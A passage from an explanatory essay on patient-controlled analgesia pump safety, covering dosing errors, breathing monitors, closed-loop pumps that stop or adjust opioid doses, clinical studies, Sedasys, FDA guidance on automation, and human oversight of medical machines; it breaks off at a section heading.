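Hospitals can prevent many concentration errors without buying a new pump. If a ward stocks morphine only at 1 mg/mL, the correct entry is always 1. The researchers who studied the Caesarean case recommended this, with special precautions for the few patients who need stronger solutions. A 30 mL cassette then holds only 30 mg, so nurses have to change it more often. The hospital must also keep the standard cassette in stock, because the Caesarean patient's overdose began when it was unavailable. No trial has measured how many overdoses this approach prevents.

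The researchers also wanted nurses to record the volume missing from the cassette, and they wanted labels marked in milligrams so that nobody had to convert. With such a label, the nurse who read 20 mg on the display could have seen that about 100 mg was gone, because the label doesn't depend on the concentration someone typed into the pump.

A second nurse provides a similar check if she reads the cassette herself. The ward nurse in the Caesarean case checked only the settings, and in Hamilton two nurses programmed the pump together and both missed the error. ISMP wants two people to separately compare the syringe, the concentration and the settings before the infusion starts. ECRI, an American organisation that evaluates medical equipment, considers such checks effective but too time-consuming for every infusion. It would reserve them for selected high-risk drugs, and PCA opioids are an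 obvious choice.

Some hospitals still rely mainly on nurses to keep pain pumps safe. In interviews for *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, staff in Saudi Arabia described inconsistent double-checking and limited access to monitors that could detect slow breathing. One nurse, who checked the concentration and lockout and watched the patient's breathing, said, "For PCA, the safety is me." The nurse added that having five other patients to look after made PCA less safe.

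## Pain pumps that stop when breathing slows

A nurse with five other patients can't watch one patient's breathing all night. Engineers have proposed connecting the pain pump to a breathing monitor, so that the pump stops automatically when the patient's breathing slows. The nurse would still programme the pump and the patient would still press the button, but the drug would stop even if neither of them noticed an overdose.

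### Why sleepiness protects the patient

A drowsy patient tends to stop pressing the button, so PCA already has a safeguard that needs no electronics. In Drug Topics' *JCAHO issues alert on PCA by proxy*, ISMP president Michael Cohen calls this a "built-in safety feature" and adds that the doses are normally too small to cause sedation.

The safeguard does not limit a background infusion. If the infusion runs at 1 mg an hour, a patient who falls asleep at midnight receives another 6 mg by six in the morning.

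The safeguard also depends on the drug acting quickly, but morphine can take 15 minutes or more to reach its full effect. With a six-minute lockout interval, a patient in severe pain could take three doses in 12 minutes, before the first has fully acted. The doses are normally small enough for this to be harmless. But if each dose is too large, the patient may not become sleepy enough to stop pressing until after the third.

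In *Improving the Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusions with Safety Interlocks*, Cortès, Krishnan and colleagues (2007) wrote that the protection only seemed "inherent", since patients had been harmed despite it. They listed programming errors among the main reasons.

### When someone else presses the button

Pressing the button for the patient, which hospitals call PCA by proxy, removes the safeguard completely. Relatives or staff who do this usually want to keep the patient comfortable, and may be responding to a sleeping patient's groan or frown. But the pump can't detect who is pressing the button, so it will deliver a dose to someone who is already too sedated to ask for one.

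In December 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and was then known as JCAHO, issued an alert about PCA by proxy. *JCAHO alert gives new recommendations for PCA* (2005) gives the figures behind the alert. US Pharmacopeia, an organisation that collected reports of medication errors, had received 6,069 reports of PCA errors of all kinds, of which 460 involved some harm to the patient and five involved a death. The commission's own database contained one case of PCA by proxy. US Pharmacopeia's databases contained 12 proxy cases attributed to family members, two to a nurse and one to a pharmacist.

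Fifteen cases is a small number compared with 6,069, but reports are a poor way to count this error. Staff may not have been in the room to see it, and a relative who pressed the button may not realise that it mattered or may not want to admit it.

The commission recommended choosing patients more carefully, since some are too young, too confused or too drowsy to use the button properly. It also recommended closer monitoring, written instructions for families and perhaps warning tags on the buttons. Gwinnett Hospital System in Georgia planned signs reading "Only patients should press this button." One of its nurses acknowledged that a daughter might recognise her elderly mother's pain before a nurse did, but said the daughter should call the nurse. PSNet's *Patient controlled analgesia by proxy* (2016) records that the commission retired the alert in June 2016, but gives no reason.

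A sign costs almost nothing, and every hospital should probably have one, but it only works if a worried relative reads and believes it. A monitor that responds to the patient's breathing would work no matter who pressed the button, and it could also catch overdoses caused by a background infusion or a wrong drug concentration.

### What the monitors measure

Two kinds of monitor are in common use. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, shines light through the skin to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in the air a patient breathes out, counts breaths, and detects pauses between them.

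The oximeter measures oxygen saturation, which can take time to fall after breathing slows. Lee, Ayoub and colleagues (2016) warn in *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* that saturation may fall only after the patient has been harmed. They consider a capnograph much quicker to detect the problem, but it costs more and patients find it more intrusive.

Giving a patient extra oxygen makes the oximeter's warning later still. A standard approximation from physiology shows why:

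oxygen in the lungs = (share of oxygen in the inhaled air × 713) − (carbon dioxide in the lungs ÷ 0.8)

The oxygen and carbon dioxide values are pressures in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and 713 is normal air pressure minus the pressure of water vapour in the lungs. Carbon dioxide is normally about 40 mmHg and roughly doubles if a patient keeps breathing half as much air as usual.

| Breathing | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen in the lungs, ordinary air (21%) | Oxygen in the lungs, extra oxygen (28%) |
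|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 mmHg | 100 mmHg | 150 mmHg |
| Half the normal amount | 80 mmHg | 50 mmHg | 100 mmHg |

On ordinary air, the slow-breathing patient's oxygen saturation would drop to around 80%, and an oximeter would sound its alarm. On 28% oxygen, the same patient has as much oxygen in the lungs as a healthy person, so the reading looks normal while carbon dioxide builds up. A flow of about 2 litres a minute through a tube under the nose provides roughly 28% oxygen.

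That was also the average flow among the 202 surgical patients studied in *Incidence of postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression episodes in patients* (Doufas, Laporta and colleagues, 2023). Episodes of respiratory depression were 2.7 times as frequent when patients received extra oxygen as when they breathed ordinary air, but drops in oxygen saturation were no more frequent. Oxygen can weaken the drive to breathe, which may explain part of the increase. Timing may also have contributed, because many patients received oxygen soon after surgery and stopped later, when the anaesthetic had worn off.

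An oximeter can also misread oxygen saturation. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that calibration errors in patients with darker skin cause staff to miss low oxygen levels. A pump that relied on the same readings would stop too late for those patients, or not at all.

Counting breaths isn't enough either, so trying to wake the patient is still a valuable test. The 19-year-old who died after a Caesarean section was taking 20 breaths a minute when the nurse could not wake her. A pump set to stop at a low breathing rate would have kept running at that point, although another sensor might have detected a problem.

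### How often breathing slows on an ordinary ward

*Prediction of Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression on Inpatient Wards Using Continuous Capnography* (Khanna, Bergese and colleagues, 2020) reports the PRODIGY study, the largest source of evidence here. The study followed 1,335 patients at 16 hospitals in the United States, Europe and Asia in 2017 and 2018. All were receiving opioids by injection or infusion on general wards, some from patient-controlled pumps and some from nurses.

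Each patient wore an oximeter and a capnograph, typically for 24 hours. The researchers hid the readings and silenced the alarms, so the ward staff continued with their usual checks every four to eight hours. Afterwards, an independent committee examined the recordings and threw out false readings. It counted an episode of respiratory depression if any of these had occurred:

- five breaths a minute or fewer, for at least three minutes
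- oxygen saturation of 85% or lower, for at least three minutes
- exhaled carbon dioxide of 15 mmHg or lower, or 60 mmHg or higher, for at least three minutes
- a pause in breathing of more than 30 seconds
- a breathing problem caused by opioids that staff noticed and had to treat

By this definition, 614 patients (46%) had at least one episode. Earlier studies found rates of only 0.3% to 21%, most likely because intermittent checks miss so many episodes. Khanna and colleagues cite one investigation in which checks every four to six hours missed more than 90% of long periods of low oxygen.

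But 46% of the patients were not close to death. Nearly all of the 614 had pauses in breathing, which are also common in people with sleep apnoea who have taken no opioids, and the study had no comparison group without the drugs. Only ten patients needed rescue treatment while they were on the monitors. That is about 1 in 130, and Khanna and colleagues cite other studies that put the figure nearer 1 in 1,000 ward patients. A pump that stopped for every patient with an episode would have interrupted treatment for about 61 patients for each one who needed rescue:

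614 ÷ 10 = 61

The patients with episodes stayed in hospital about three days longer on average, but they were also older and more often had heart failure, so the slow breathing may not have caused the longer stay. Their typical opioid dose was slightly lower than that of the other patients, which suggests that staff could not have found them by looking for large doses.

Khanna and colleagues used the results to build a risk score based on age, sex, sleep disorders, heart failure and whether the patient had taken opioids before. In the highest-risk third, 65% had an episode, compared with 24% in the lowest. The score could help a hospital with too few monitors decide who should get one, but about a quarter of the low-risk patients would still have had an episode. Medtronic paid for the study and makes the monitors used in it.

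### Connecting the monitor to the pump

A monitor's alarm is useful only if someone hears it and comes. David Arney, Miroslav Pajic, Insup Lee, Julian Goldman and colleagues studied a system that stops the PCA pump automatically. A pulse oximeter measures the patient's heart rate and oxygen saturation. Software called a supervisor receives the readings over a network and stops the pump if they indicate danger.

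The supervisor can withhold the drug but, unlike machines that set the dose themselves, it can't raise the dose or give one the patient didn't ask for. *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) describes a version that also alerts a clinician when it stops the pump.

Lee and colleagues explain the stopping rule with two regions. In the critical region, the patient is in immediate danger. An "alarming" region surrounds it, where the readings are worrying but not yet dangerous. The supervisor stops the pump as soon as the patient enters the alarming region. If that region is too small, the pump stops too late, and if it's too large, the pump keeps stopping for patients who are in pain but not in danger.

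### Fitting the delays into the time available

The pump stops in time only if all the delays between the first worrying reading and the end of the drug's effect fit within the time before the patient reaches the critical region. Mangharam and Pappas present this condition in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, with example values for the longest delay at each step.

| Delay | Symbol | Seconds |
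|---|---|---|
| The oximeter produces a reading | t_sensor | 1 |
| The network carries the messages | t_network | 0.5 |
| The supervisor makes its decision | t_software | 0.2 |
| The pump processes the command | t_pump | 0.1 |
| The pump comes to a stop | t_stop | 2 |
| Drug already given continues to take effect | t_drug | 10 |

If t_crit is the shortest time a patient can take to get from the edge of the alarming region to the critical region, the condition is:

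t_sensor + t_network + t_software + t_pump + t_stop + t_drug ≤ t_crit

With these values, the left side adds up to 13.8 seconds.

To find t_crit, the researchers needed a model of the patient. In theirs, saturation falls quickly at first and then more slowly towards a floor, S_min, at a rate set by a number α. The time from the alarm level to the critical level is then:

t_crit = (1 ÷ α) × ln[(S_alarm − S_min) ÷ (S_critical − S_min)]

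As an invented example, take an alarm level of 92%, a critical level of 85%, a floor of 70% and an α of 0.01 per second:

t_crit = 100 × ln(22 ÷ 15) = 38 seconds

The delays of 13.8 seconds would be well below t_crit. For a patient who deteriorated three times as fast, t_crit would be only about 13 seconds, and the pump would stop too late. The researchers therefore used ranges of values to represent different patients and took the shortest t_crit that any combination of those values produced.

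*Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* describes a two-stage test of the design. The researchers first simulated the patient and the devices in detail to obtain the timings. They then put the timings into a simpler model and used a model checker, a program that works through every possible sequence of events, to see whether the patient could ever reach the critical region.

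This is a stronger check than running a few hundred simulations and finding no deaths, but it applies only to the model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a linear relationship between the amount of drug in the blood and the vital signs, and that they did not try to determine where the two regions should begin.

The ten seconds for the drug is the value that matters most, and for morphine it looks much too short. If a dose went on depressing the patient's breathing for 15 minutes after the pump had stopped, the total would be:

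3.8 + 900 = 903.8 seconds

The electronics would account for less than half a percent of that delay, so a faster network would make no practical difference. The alarming region would have to begin a quarter of an hour before the danger. Stopping the pump prevents further doses but doesn't remove the drug already given, so it is essential to alert a clinician, who can wake the patient, help them breathe or give naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids.

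### When the connection fails

In the simplest design, the supervisor sends a "stop" command when the readings get worse. If the network fails at that moment, the pump never receives the command and keeps running. *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* reports that a simple controller from earlier work did not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures, but a more complex one did.

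The remedy is to have the pump run only while it has permission from the supervisor. Each permission, which Feng and colleagues call a ticket, lasts for a limited time, and the supervisor keeps sending new ones while the readings are good. When the readings worsen, the supervisor can stop the pump, and if the network has failed, the pump stops anyway when its last ticket expires.

A ticket must be short enough that the pump could run until it expires without endangering the patient. If the supervisor sent a 60-second ticket every ten seconds, a 30-second break in the connection would have no effect, but the pump would stop within a minute if the connection stayed down. Ten-second tickets would stop the pump sooner, but the patient would lose pain relief whenever one message went missing.

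*Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes another way to deal with short breaks in communication. Each message lists instructions for the next several rounds. If no new message comes, the device follows them in order and then switches to a safe mode.

Stopping is a reasonable safe mode for a pain pump because, as Lee and colleagues argue, some extra pain for a limited time is better than an overdose. Stopping some other machines can kill the patient. Lee and colleagues mention patients who died because staff paused a ventilator to take a sharp X-ray and nobody restarted it. They prefer to leave the ventilator running and have the X-ray machine take its picture in the short gap between breaths.

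Feng and colleagues use the ticket to argue that the connected pump is at least as safe as an ordinary one. A faulty supervisor might issue a ticket when it shouldn't, but a ticket can't make the pump exceed the programme a clinician entered. At worst, the patient would get what an ordinary pump would have delivered. The argument holds only if the pump handles tickets correctly, which the manufacturer would have to prove.

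### False stops and ignored alarms

A pump can stop unnecessarily if the patient's movement disturbs the sensor, or if the finger clip falls off and the change in signal is mistaken for an emergency. The patient then gets no pain medicine when pressing the button.

PRODIGY recorded how the monitors' alarms compared with the committee's verdicts.

| Alarm | Confirmed episodes it detected | Alarms that were confirmed episodes |
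|---|---|---|
| Pause in breathing | 95% | 19% |
| Low breathing rate | 22% | 13% |
| Low exhaled carbon dioxide | 19% | 8% |
| Low oxygen saturation | 6% | 18% |
| Low saturation and low carbon dioxide together | 2.5% | 30% |

Alarms based on a single signal were right less than one time in five. Requiring two abnormal signals at once made an alarm more likely to be right, but missed almost all episodes. The first row overstates the capnograph's performance because a long pause in breathing was part of the definition of an episode.

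The 6% for low saturation is a problem for a system that relies on an oximeter, like the one Arney and colleagues studied, but it is less serious than it appears because a 40-second pause in breathing counts as an episode and may do no harm. An oximeter could miss hundreds of these pauses and still catch the few patients who need rescue. PRODIGY had too few rescues to show whether it would. Most of the patients whose monitors flagged a possible episode were also on extra oxygen, which makes an oximeter less useful.

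An illustrative example shows what false stops could cost. Suppose 1,000 patients use connected pumps for 24 hours each. Five get into real danger, and the system stops the pump for all five. It also stops a pump wrongly once in every 48 hours of use:

1,000 × 24 ÷ 48 = 500 false stops

Only 5 of the 505 stops, or 1%, would be necessary. If a nurse took 20 minutes to restart each pump after a false stop, patients would lose about 167 hours of pain relief in total.

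Now suppose the supervisor waits to see whether a bad reading lasts for 30 seconds, and this eliminates 90% of the false stops. There would be 50 false stops instead of 500, and about 9% of all stops would be necessary. But the wait raises the total delay from 13.8 seconds to 43.8, which is more than the 38 seconds available in the earlier example. Other patients would have their pain relief interrupted less often, but the pump would stop too late for those who deteriorate fastest.

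Letting the pump restart by itself when the readings recover would shorten a false stop from 20 minutes to perhaps one. That seems sensible when a finger clip slips off and is put back on. After a real drop in saturation, somebody should check the patient before the pump restarts.

Nurses who hear hundreds of false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. An automatic stop partly addresses this, because the pump stops even if no one responds. But the drug already in the patient keeps acting, so a nurse who has learned to ignore the alert may still arrive too late.

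### What happens on real wards

Some pumps on sale can already pause PCA when a connected monitor's readings cross a limit, but the best hospital figures come from monitoring alone. One hospital used continuous capnography, with alarms that staff could hear, for ward patients on PCA. Emergency calls to rescue patients from the effects of opioids fell by half, and transfers to higher levels of care fell by 79%. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed, and the result can't show how much an automatic stop would add. Khanna and colleagues noted in 2020 that no trial had tested whether continuous monitoring reduces hospital deaths.

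Poor monitoring appears often in reports of harm. According to *Sentinel Event Alert* (2012), 29% of the opioid-related events that hospitals reported to the Joint Commission between 2004 and 2011 involved improper monitoring, and 47% involved a wrong dose. An automatic stop could have limited the harm in either group if the patient was wearing a working sensor.

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review of machines that adjust blood-pressure drugs, supports the same precautions. It calls for a safe response whenever any component becomes unavailable and describes human supervision as still essential.

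Once the pump can stop itself, staff may check the patient less often, or prescribe larger doses because they expect the system to correct any mistake. Feng and colleagues list this among the hazards of their own design. Either change would undermine the argument that the connected pump is at least as safe as an ordinary one, which depends on doses and care staying the same.

They propose training and a reliable alarm for failures of the system itself. The alarm is the better protection, since a nurse can't make up for a failed sensor she doesn't know about. Hospitals could also keep the usual schedule of bedside checks after installing the pumps, at least until they have evidence that fewer checks are safe. Nurses would then save no time, though saving time may be one reason a hospital bought the system.

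## Machines that set the dose from vital signs

Unlike a pump whose automation can only stop delivery, a machine that sets the dose may give more than a clinician programmed. If it raises the dose when its readings suggest the patient needs more, a false reading can cause an overdose. Designers accept this risk because the right dose differs between patients and changes by the hour, while a ward nurse reprogrammes a pump only occasionally.

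### How a feedback loop sets a dose

A clinician chooses a target, such as a particular blood pressure. A sensor measures the patient's actual pressure, software called a controller compares it with the target and calculates how much drug to give, and a pump delivers that amount. The drug changes the patient's blood pressure, the sensor takes another reading, and the loop repeats.

The simplest controller changes the rate in proportion to the gap:

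change in rate = gain × (target − measurement)

If the gain were 0.1 ml an hour for each mmHg (an invented figure), a pressure 10 mmHg below the target would make the pump run 1 ml an hour faster. A higher gain brings the pressure to the target sooner but is more likely to overshoot it.

Delay also causes overshooting. If the controller adjusts the rate every minute and the drug takes five minutes to act, the controller will raise the rate five times before the first increase has any effect. The pressure then climbs past the target, and the controller may cut the rate too far. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests limits on the total drug delivered, including any that has yet to take effect.

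### What the patient's button tells the machine

No sensor measures pain. Heart rate and blood pressure may rise when a patient is in pain, but they also rise with fear or fever. Some machines used under general anaesthesia estimate the body's reaction to surgery from the heartbeat or pulse, because the patient can't answer questions. An awake patient can press a button to signal that the pain relief so far is not enough.

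It is harder to tell why a patient isn't pressing the button. She may be comfortable, asleep, dangerously sedated or unable to find it. Vital signs can help identify dangerous sedation.

Button presses can also be a misleading sign of pain. When someone other than the patient presses the button, known as PCA by proxy, an ordinary pump can deliver only what its fixed settings allow, but a machine that uses frequent presses as evidence of pain might also make the next doses larger or easier to get.

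### Remifentanil during labour

Anaesthetists at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore have built pumps that use both the patient's button presses and vital signs. They call the method vital-signs-controlled, patient-assisted intravenous analgesia, or VPIA. *A case series of vital signs‐controlled, patient‐assisted intravenous analgesia (VPIA) using remifentanil* (Leong, Sng and colleagues, 2017) describes its use by 29 women in labour. Remifentanil, an opioid, wears off within minutes, so pausing the pump helps much sooner than it would with morphine.

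ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Case Series of VPIA Using Remifentanil for Labour and Delivery*, a copy of the study's registration, describes the algorithm. The system reviewed each woman's button use in 15-minute periods, then adjusted both the demand dose and a background infusion. If her oxygen saturation or heart rate reached a critical value, the system paused the pump and reduced the doses.

This machine set how much drug a woman received, because the infusion flowed whether or not she pressed the button. If she fell asleep one minute into a period, the infusion might continue at the same rate for another 14 minutes unless her vital signs changed.

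Oxygen saturation fell below 95% for more than a minute in 15 of the 29 women (52%), and heart rate fell below 60 for more than a minute in seven (24%). Leong and colleagues report that the system responded appropriately and prevented further episodes of both. They may be right, but their study had no comparison group. *Current Perspectives on Remifentanil-PCA for Labor Analgesia*, a review, reports that most drops in oxygen saturation with remifentanil are short and end without treatment. Saturation can also fall after a contraction in women who have had an epidural or no pain relief. Some of the 15 women would probably have recovered as quickly with an ordinary pump.

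The hospital also registered a study of an improved algorithm and a purpose-built pump. MedPath's *VPIA Remifentanil for Labour Pain to Reduce Maternal Desaturation* lists the study's target as 25 women, again with no comparison group, and its status as unknown.

### Morphine after surgery

For morphine, the Singapore group gave the machine less power. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* describes a pump that kept each dose at 1 mg and varied only the lockout interval. The algorithm worked as follows:

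1. The lockout started at seven minutes. While vital signs were normal, the pump could shorten or lengthen it according to how often the patient obtained a dose.
2. The pump averaged its readings over 15 seconds. If the average crossed a safety limit, or the sensor supplied no reading for the whole 15 seconds, the pump paused.
3. At the end of the pause, the pump checked the vital signs again. If they had recovered, it resumed with a longer lockout. If not, it sounded an alarm.
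4. Critically abnormal readings triggered an emergency stop. The patient could get no more doses until a doctor or nurse had reviewed her and restarted the pump.

Changing the lockout changes the most a patient can take. With a seven-minute lockout and 1 mg doses, the maximum is:

60 ÷ 7 = 8.6 mg an hour

At five minutes it would be 12 mg. But a patient who has fallen asleep and stopped pressing the button gets no drug in either case, so this design keeps the natural safeguard that a background infusion weakens.

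Nineteen women used the pump for at least 24 hours after gynaecological operations in 2017. They took an average of 12.5 mg of morphine in the first 24 hours, although a fixed seven-minute lockout would have allowed about 205 mg. Adjusting the lockout by a few minutes could therefore have made a difference only when a woman pressed several times in quick succession.

| Event | Women affected, out of 19 |
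|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 95% at any point | 19 |
| Below 95% for more than one minute | 13 |
| Below 95% for more than five minutes | 6 |
| Below 90% for more than one minute | 2 |
| At least one safety pause | 14 |
| At least one emergency stop | 10 |

The women were satisfied with the pump, and none had a clinically significant breathing problem. Their median pain score when moving fell from 5 out of 10 after 12 hours to 3 after 24 hours. At rest, it was 0 after 24 hours.

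The emergency stops are the most worrying result. Ten women lost access to morphine until a staff member came, although only two had an oxygen saturation below 90% for more than a minute. The stops may have prevented something worse, but many may also have been unnecessary, and the researchers acknowledge that disturbed signals could set off false alerts. The heart rate limit also looks too strict. Six women had pauses because their heart rate fell below 60 while their oxygen was normal, but many healthy people have a heart rate in the fifties when they sleep.

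The women's saturation was below 95% for a median of 1.9% of the time. In an earlier study, patients spent about 65% of their first night after surgery below that level, and the researchers suggest that the new pump might explain the difference. But the two studies covered different patients, and the earlier figure was for nights only. The new pump also changed the lockout only modestly, and few women pressed the button often enough for the lockout to limit them, so the pump is unlikely to account for much of such a large gap.

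### How many patients a safety trial would need

The researchers considered 18 patients enough because each would supply at least 1,200 oxygen readings, or 21,600 in total. But readings taken a minute apart from the same woman are not independent. If her saturation is 94% at noon, it will probably be about 94% at 12:01. So although the readings can describe how these 18 women fared, they are little help in predicting how other women would fare.

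The absence of serious breathing problems is only slightly reassuring. Even if the pump caused one in 15% of patients, the chance of seeing none among 19 would be:

0.85¹⁹ = 0.046, or about 1 in 22

Showing that the pump is safer than an ordinary one would also require a comparison group. The table gives the estimated number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk, at the conventional 5% significance threshold.

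| Event | Rate with an ordinary pump | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Need for rescue treatment | 0.1% | 47,000 |
| Saturation below 90% for over a minute, as found in past records | 1.62% | 2,900 |
| The same event, if continuous monitoring finds it in 10% of patients | 10% | 430 |

The first rate is the lower of the two rescue rates in the PRODIGY paper. The second comes from an earlier study of Chinese patients on PCA morphine, which the Singapore researchers cite. The third is close to the rate in the Singapore study itself, where saturation fell that low in two women in 19. Continuous monitoring makes a trial more practical because it detects more events, but a minute at 89% saturation is a poor substitute for death or rescue as a trial outcome.

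Both Singapore groups were far too small to show a safety benefit. The morphine study left out women with sleep apnoea or serious lung disease, who are more likely to stop breathing on opioids and so have the most to gain from the pump. They might also have the most false stops, because their oxygen levels are often low even without the drug.

A follow-up trial began in March 2021 with a pump that also measures breathing rate. The trial's main outcome is how often the rate falls below eight breaths a minute. According to Syfrah (2019), which republishes trial registrations, the target is 40 women in a single group, and the trial again excludes women with sleep apnoea. But the description in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vital signs integrated patient assisted intravenous opioid analgesia for post surgical pain* mentions 150 women. Even 150 would be too few, and no number would be enough without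 a comparison group. According to DataLookout's *Vital Signs-Integrated Patient-Assisted Intravenous Opioid Analgesia for Post Surgical Pain*, the hospital has moved the completion date from 2023 to 2025 and then to December 2027.

### Why Sedasys failed

Sedasys got much further than the Singapore pumps. Johnson & Johnson developed it to give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations, and the FDA approved it in 2013. According to *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, it monitored blood pressure, oxygen saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide and the heart's electrical activity. It also prompted patients to respond to sounds. A patient who stops responding is probably too deeply sedated, so Sedasys could directly test the effect it was meant to control, which a pain pump cannot do.

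Sedasys could reduce or stop the propofol by itself. Staff still chose suitable patients, set the rate and decided whether to increase it, and they had to help any patient who stopped breathing. The machine was meant to let an endoscopy team use propofol without an anaesthetist at the bedside. The people who would have to take over were therefore less practised than an anaesthetist at rescuing an oversedated patient. The FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available.

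In the main trial, of 1,000 patients, those sedated with Sedasys had less severe drops in oxygen and recovered faster than those who received the usual combination of a sedative and an opioid. But the two groups received different drugs, and propofol, which Sedasys gives, wears off quickly even when a person gives it. The trial supported using Sedasys instead of the older drugs, but it could not show that the machine gave propofol more safely than a trained person would.

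Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales. One clinical reason for the poor sales was that the FDA had approved it only for minimal to moderate sedation in fairly healthy adults, while many endoscopists were used to the deeper sedation that anaesthetists provide. The machine saved money only if it replaced an anaesthetist's time, so a clinic that still needed anaesthetists for sicker patients, or for those who wanted to be fully asleep, would have saved less. The withdrawal ended the chance to learn from years of routine use, though poor sales are not evidence that the machine was unsafe.

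### What should happen when a sensor fails

The FDA's guidance, issued seven years after Sedasys left the market, covers machines that adjust a treatment using measurements from the patient's body. Its examples include automatic insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough to control a drug. A nurse who sees an odd number on a monitor can look at the patient before acting, but a controller may act on it at once. Pulse oximeters tend to be less accurate at low saturations, where an error matters most. The agency therefore wants manufacturers to establish how the controller responds to poor or missing signals. Some machines will also need to detect a failing sensor and switch to a backup.

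If the machine can't continue safely, it should enter a fallback mode suited to the drug. The FDA gives the example of a machine that loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues to deliver the drug at a preset rate. This makes sense for an anaesthetic during surgery, because stopping it could let the patient wake up. An opioid pump on a ward should usually stop instead, as the Singapore pump did when it had no readings for 15 seconds.

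A clinician who takes over from the machine needs to know more than the current vital signs. The FDA recommends that the display show:

- how much drug the machine has delivered
- how the vital signs have changed
- why the machine switched modes
- how to fix the problem

The first item is essential with a slow drug such as morphine. If a nurse finds a patient in pain and doesn't know that the machine gave three doses in the past 20 minutes, the nurse might give another before those have taken full effect. Similarly, when the nurse hands control back, the machine may have no record of the doses the nurse gave. The FDA suggests that the machine prompt for any treatment the patient received in the meantime, so that it can count those doses towards its safety limits.

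The agency also tells designers to consider how long a user will take to react and whether that person can reach the controls. The driver of a Level 3 car gets at least ten seconds to respond. A ward nurse may be in another room with another patient, so a pain pump's fallback mode has to keep the patient safe for several minutes with nobody at the bedside.

### Why a stable reading can hide a deteriorating patient

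The FDA lists four ways automation can impair the people supervising it. Complacency and fading skill are familiar from cars and industrial plants. The other two are automation bias, which means believing the machine's information without verifying it, and losing awareness of the patient's condition because the machine is making the decisions.

A machine that works well can make the loss of awareness worse. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a machine controls his blood pressure. As he loses blood, the machine keeps the pressure on target by giving more of the drug that raises it. The low-pressure alarm stays silent and the nurse sees a normal reading until the pump reaches its maximum rate and the pressure collapses. Bainbridge described the same problem in automated plants in 1983. The FDA's remedy is for the machine to display how much drug it is giving and to warn staff when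 it has been running at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

That remedy would be less useful for the Singapore morphine pump, where the patient's own presses account for much of the change in dose. A sudden rise in demand could mean that the patient has started to move around, or that something has gone wrong with the surgical wound. With an ordinary pump, a patient whose pain is getting worse soon runs into the lockout and calls a nurse. A pump that shortens the lockout might relieve the pain well enough that she doesn't call, and the nurse would find out later. Alerting staff whenever the pump has shortened the lockout several times could prevent this delay.

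To counter the loss of skill, the FDA recommends training in which staff experience failures of the automation and its alarms, possibly in a simulator. Bainbridge recommended similar training for plant operators. On a ward, the skills worth practising are recognising an oversedated patient and choosing a dose without the machine's help.

### Testing whether clinicians can take over

Under the guidance, a manufacturer whose instructions rely on a user to recognise danger and intervene should supply test results showing that this protection is adequate. A carmaker, by contrast, can classify its system as Level 2 without showing that ordinary drivers can supervise it.

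The FDA also notes that simulated tests may miss some errors, because people's mistakes with automation are hard to predict until they use it in realistic conditions. The agency recommends that clinical studies record what staff do when a machine develops a fault or enters a fallback mode.

The Singapore morphine study had a good opportunity to measure how staff take over from the machine. Ten of its 19 patients had an emergency stop that a doctor or nurse on a real ward had to review. The researchers reported how many patients had stops, but not how long staff took to arrive, what they found or whether they restarted the pump correctly. The follow-up trial, still unfinished in 2026, will measure slow breathing, pain, satisfaction, anxiety and quality of life, but not takeover by staff.

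Trials under anaesthesia measure similar things. At a French burn centre, researchers randomly assigned 52 adults to receive remifentanil during surgery either from an automatic system or from staff adjusting it by hand. The main outcome was the total dose of remifentanil, which is a reasonable way to judge the controller while it is working but doesn't show what an anaesthetist would do if the controller failed an hour into an operation.

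A takeover experiment would need far fewer patients than a trial that measured deaths, and the first tests could use only simulated patients. While nurses looked after several of them, researchers could disconnect one patient's sensor or feed the machine a false reading, then record how long the nurses took to notice and respond, and whether each nurse gave a safe next dose. Repeating the test after staff had used the machine for six months would show whether their skills had faded, provided that a second group kept using ordinary pumps for comparison.

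## Two proposals for combining automation with human control

Shneiderman's 2020 framework is based on the idea that people can gain control over a machine even as it does more of the work, although a pump that adjusts its own doses seems to leave patients and nurses with less to decide. A second proposal, the theory of meaningful human control, came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. It concerns whether a machine responds to people's reasons, and whether anyone is in a position to take responsibility for what it does.

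### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Engineers have long ranked automation on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, published in 1978, run from full human control to a computer that acts alone, so each increase in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman admits that he repeated this idea in his textbook. He now puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four combinations of high and low.

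| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Digital cameras, thermostats |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

Designers should often aim for high levels of both automation and human control, but not always. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide to inflate it, and people play the piano partly for the satisfaction of getting better at it. One of his examples of a design that is high on both is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture on the screen before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct the focus by tapping the person on the screen.

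### Too much automation and too much control

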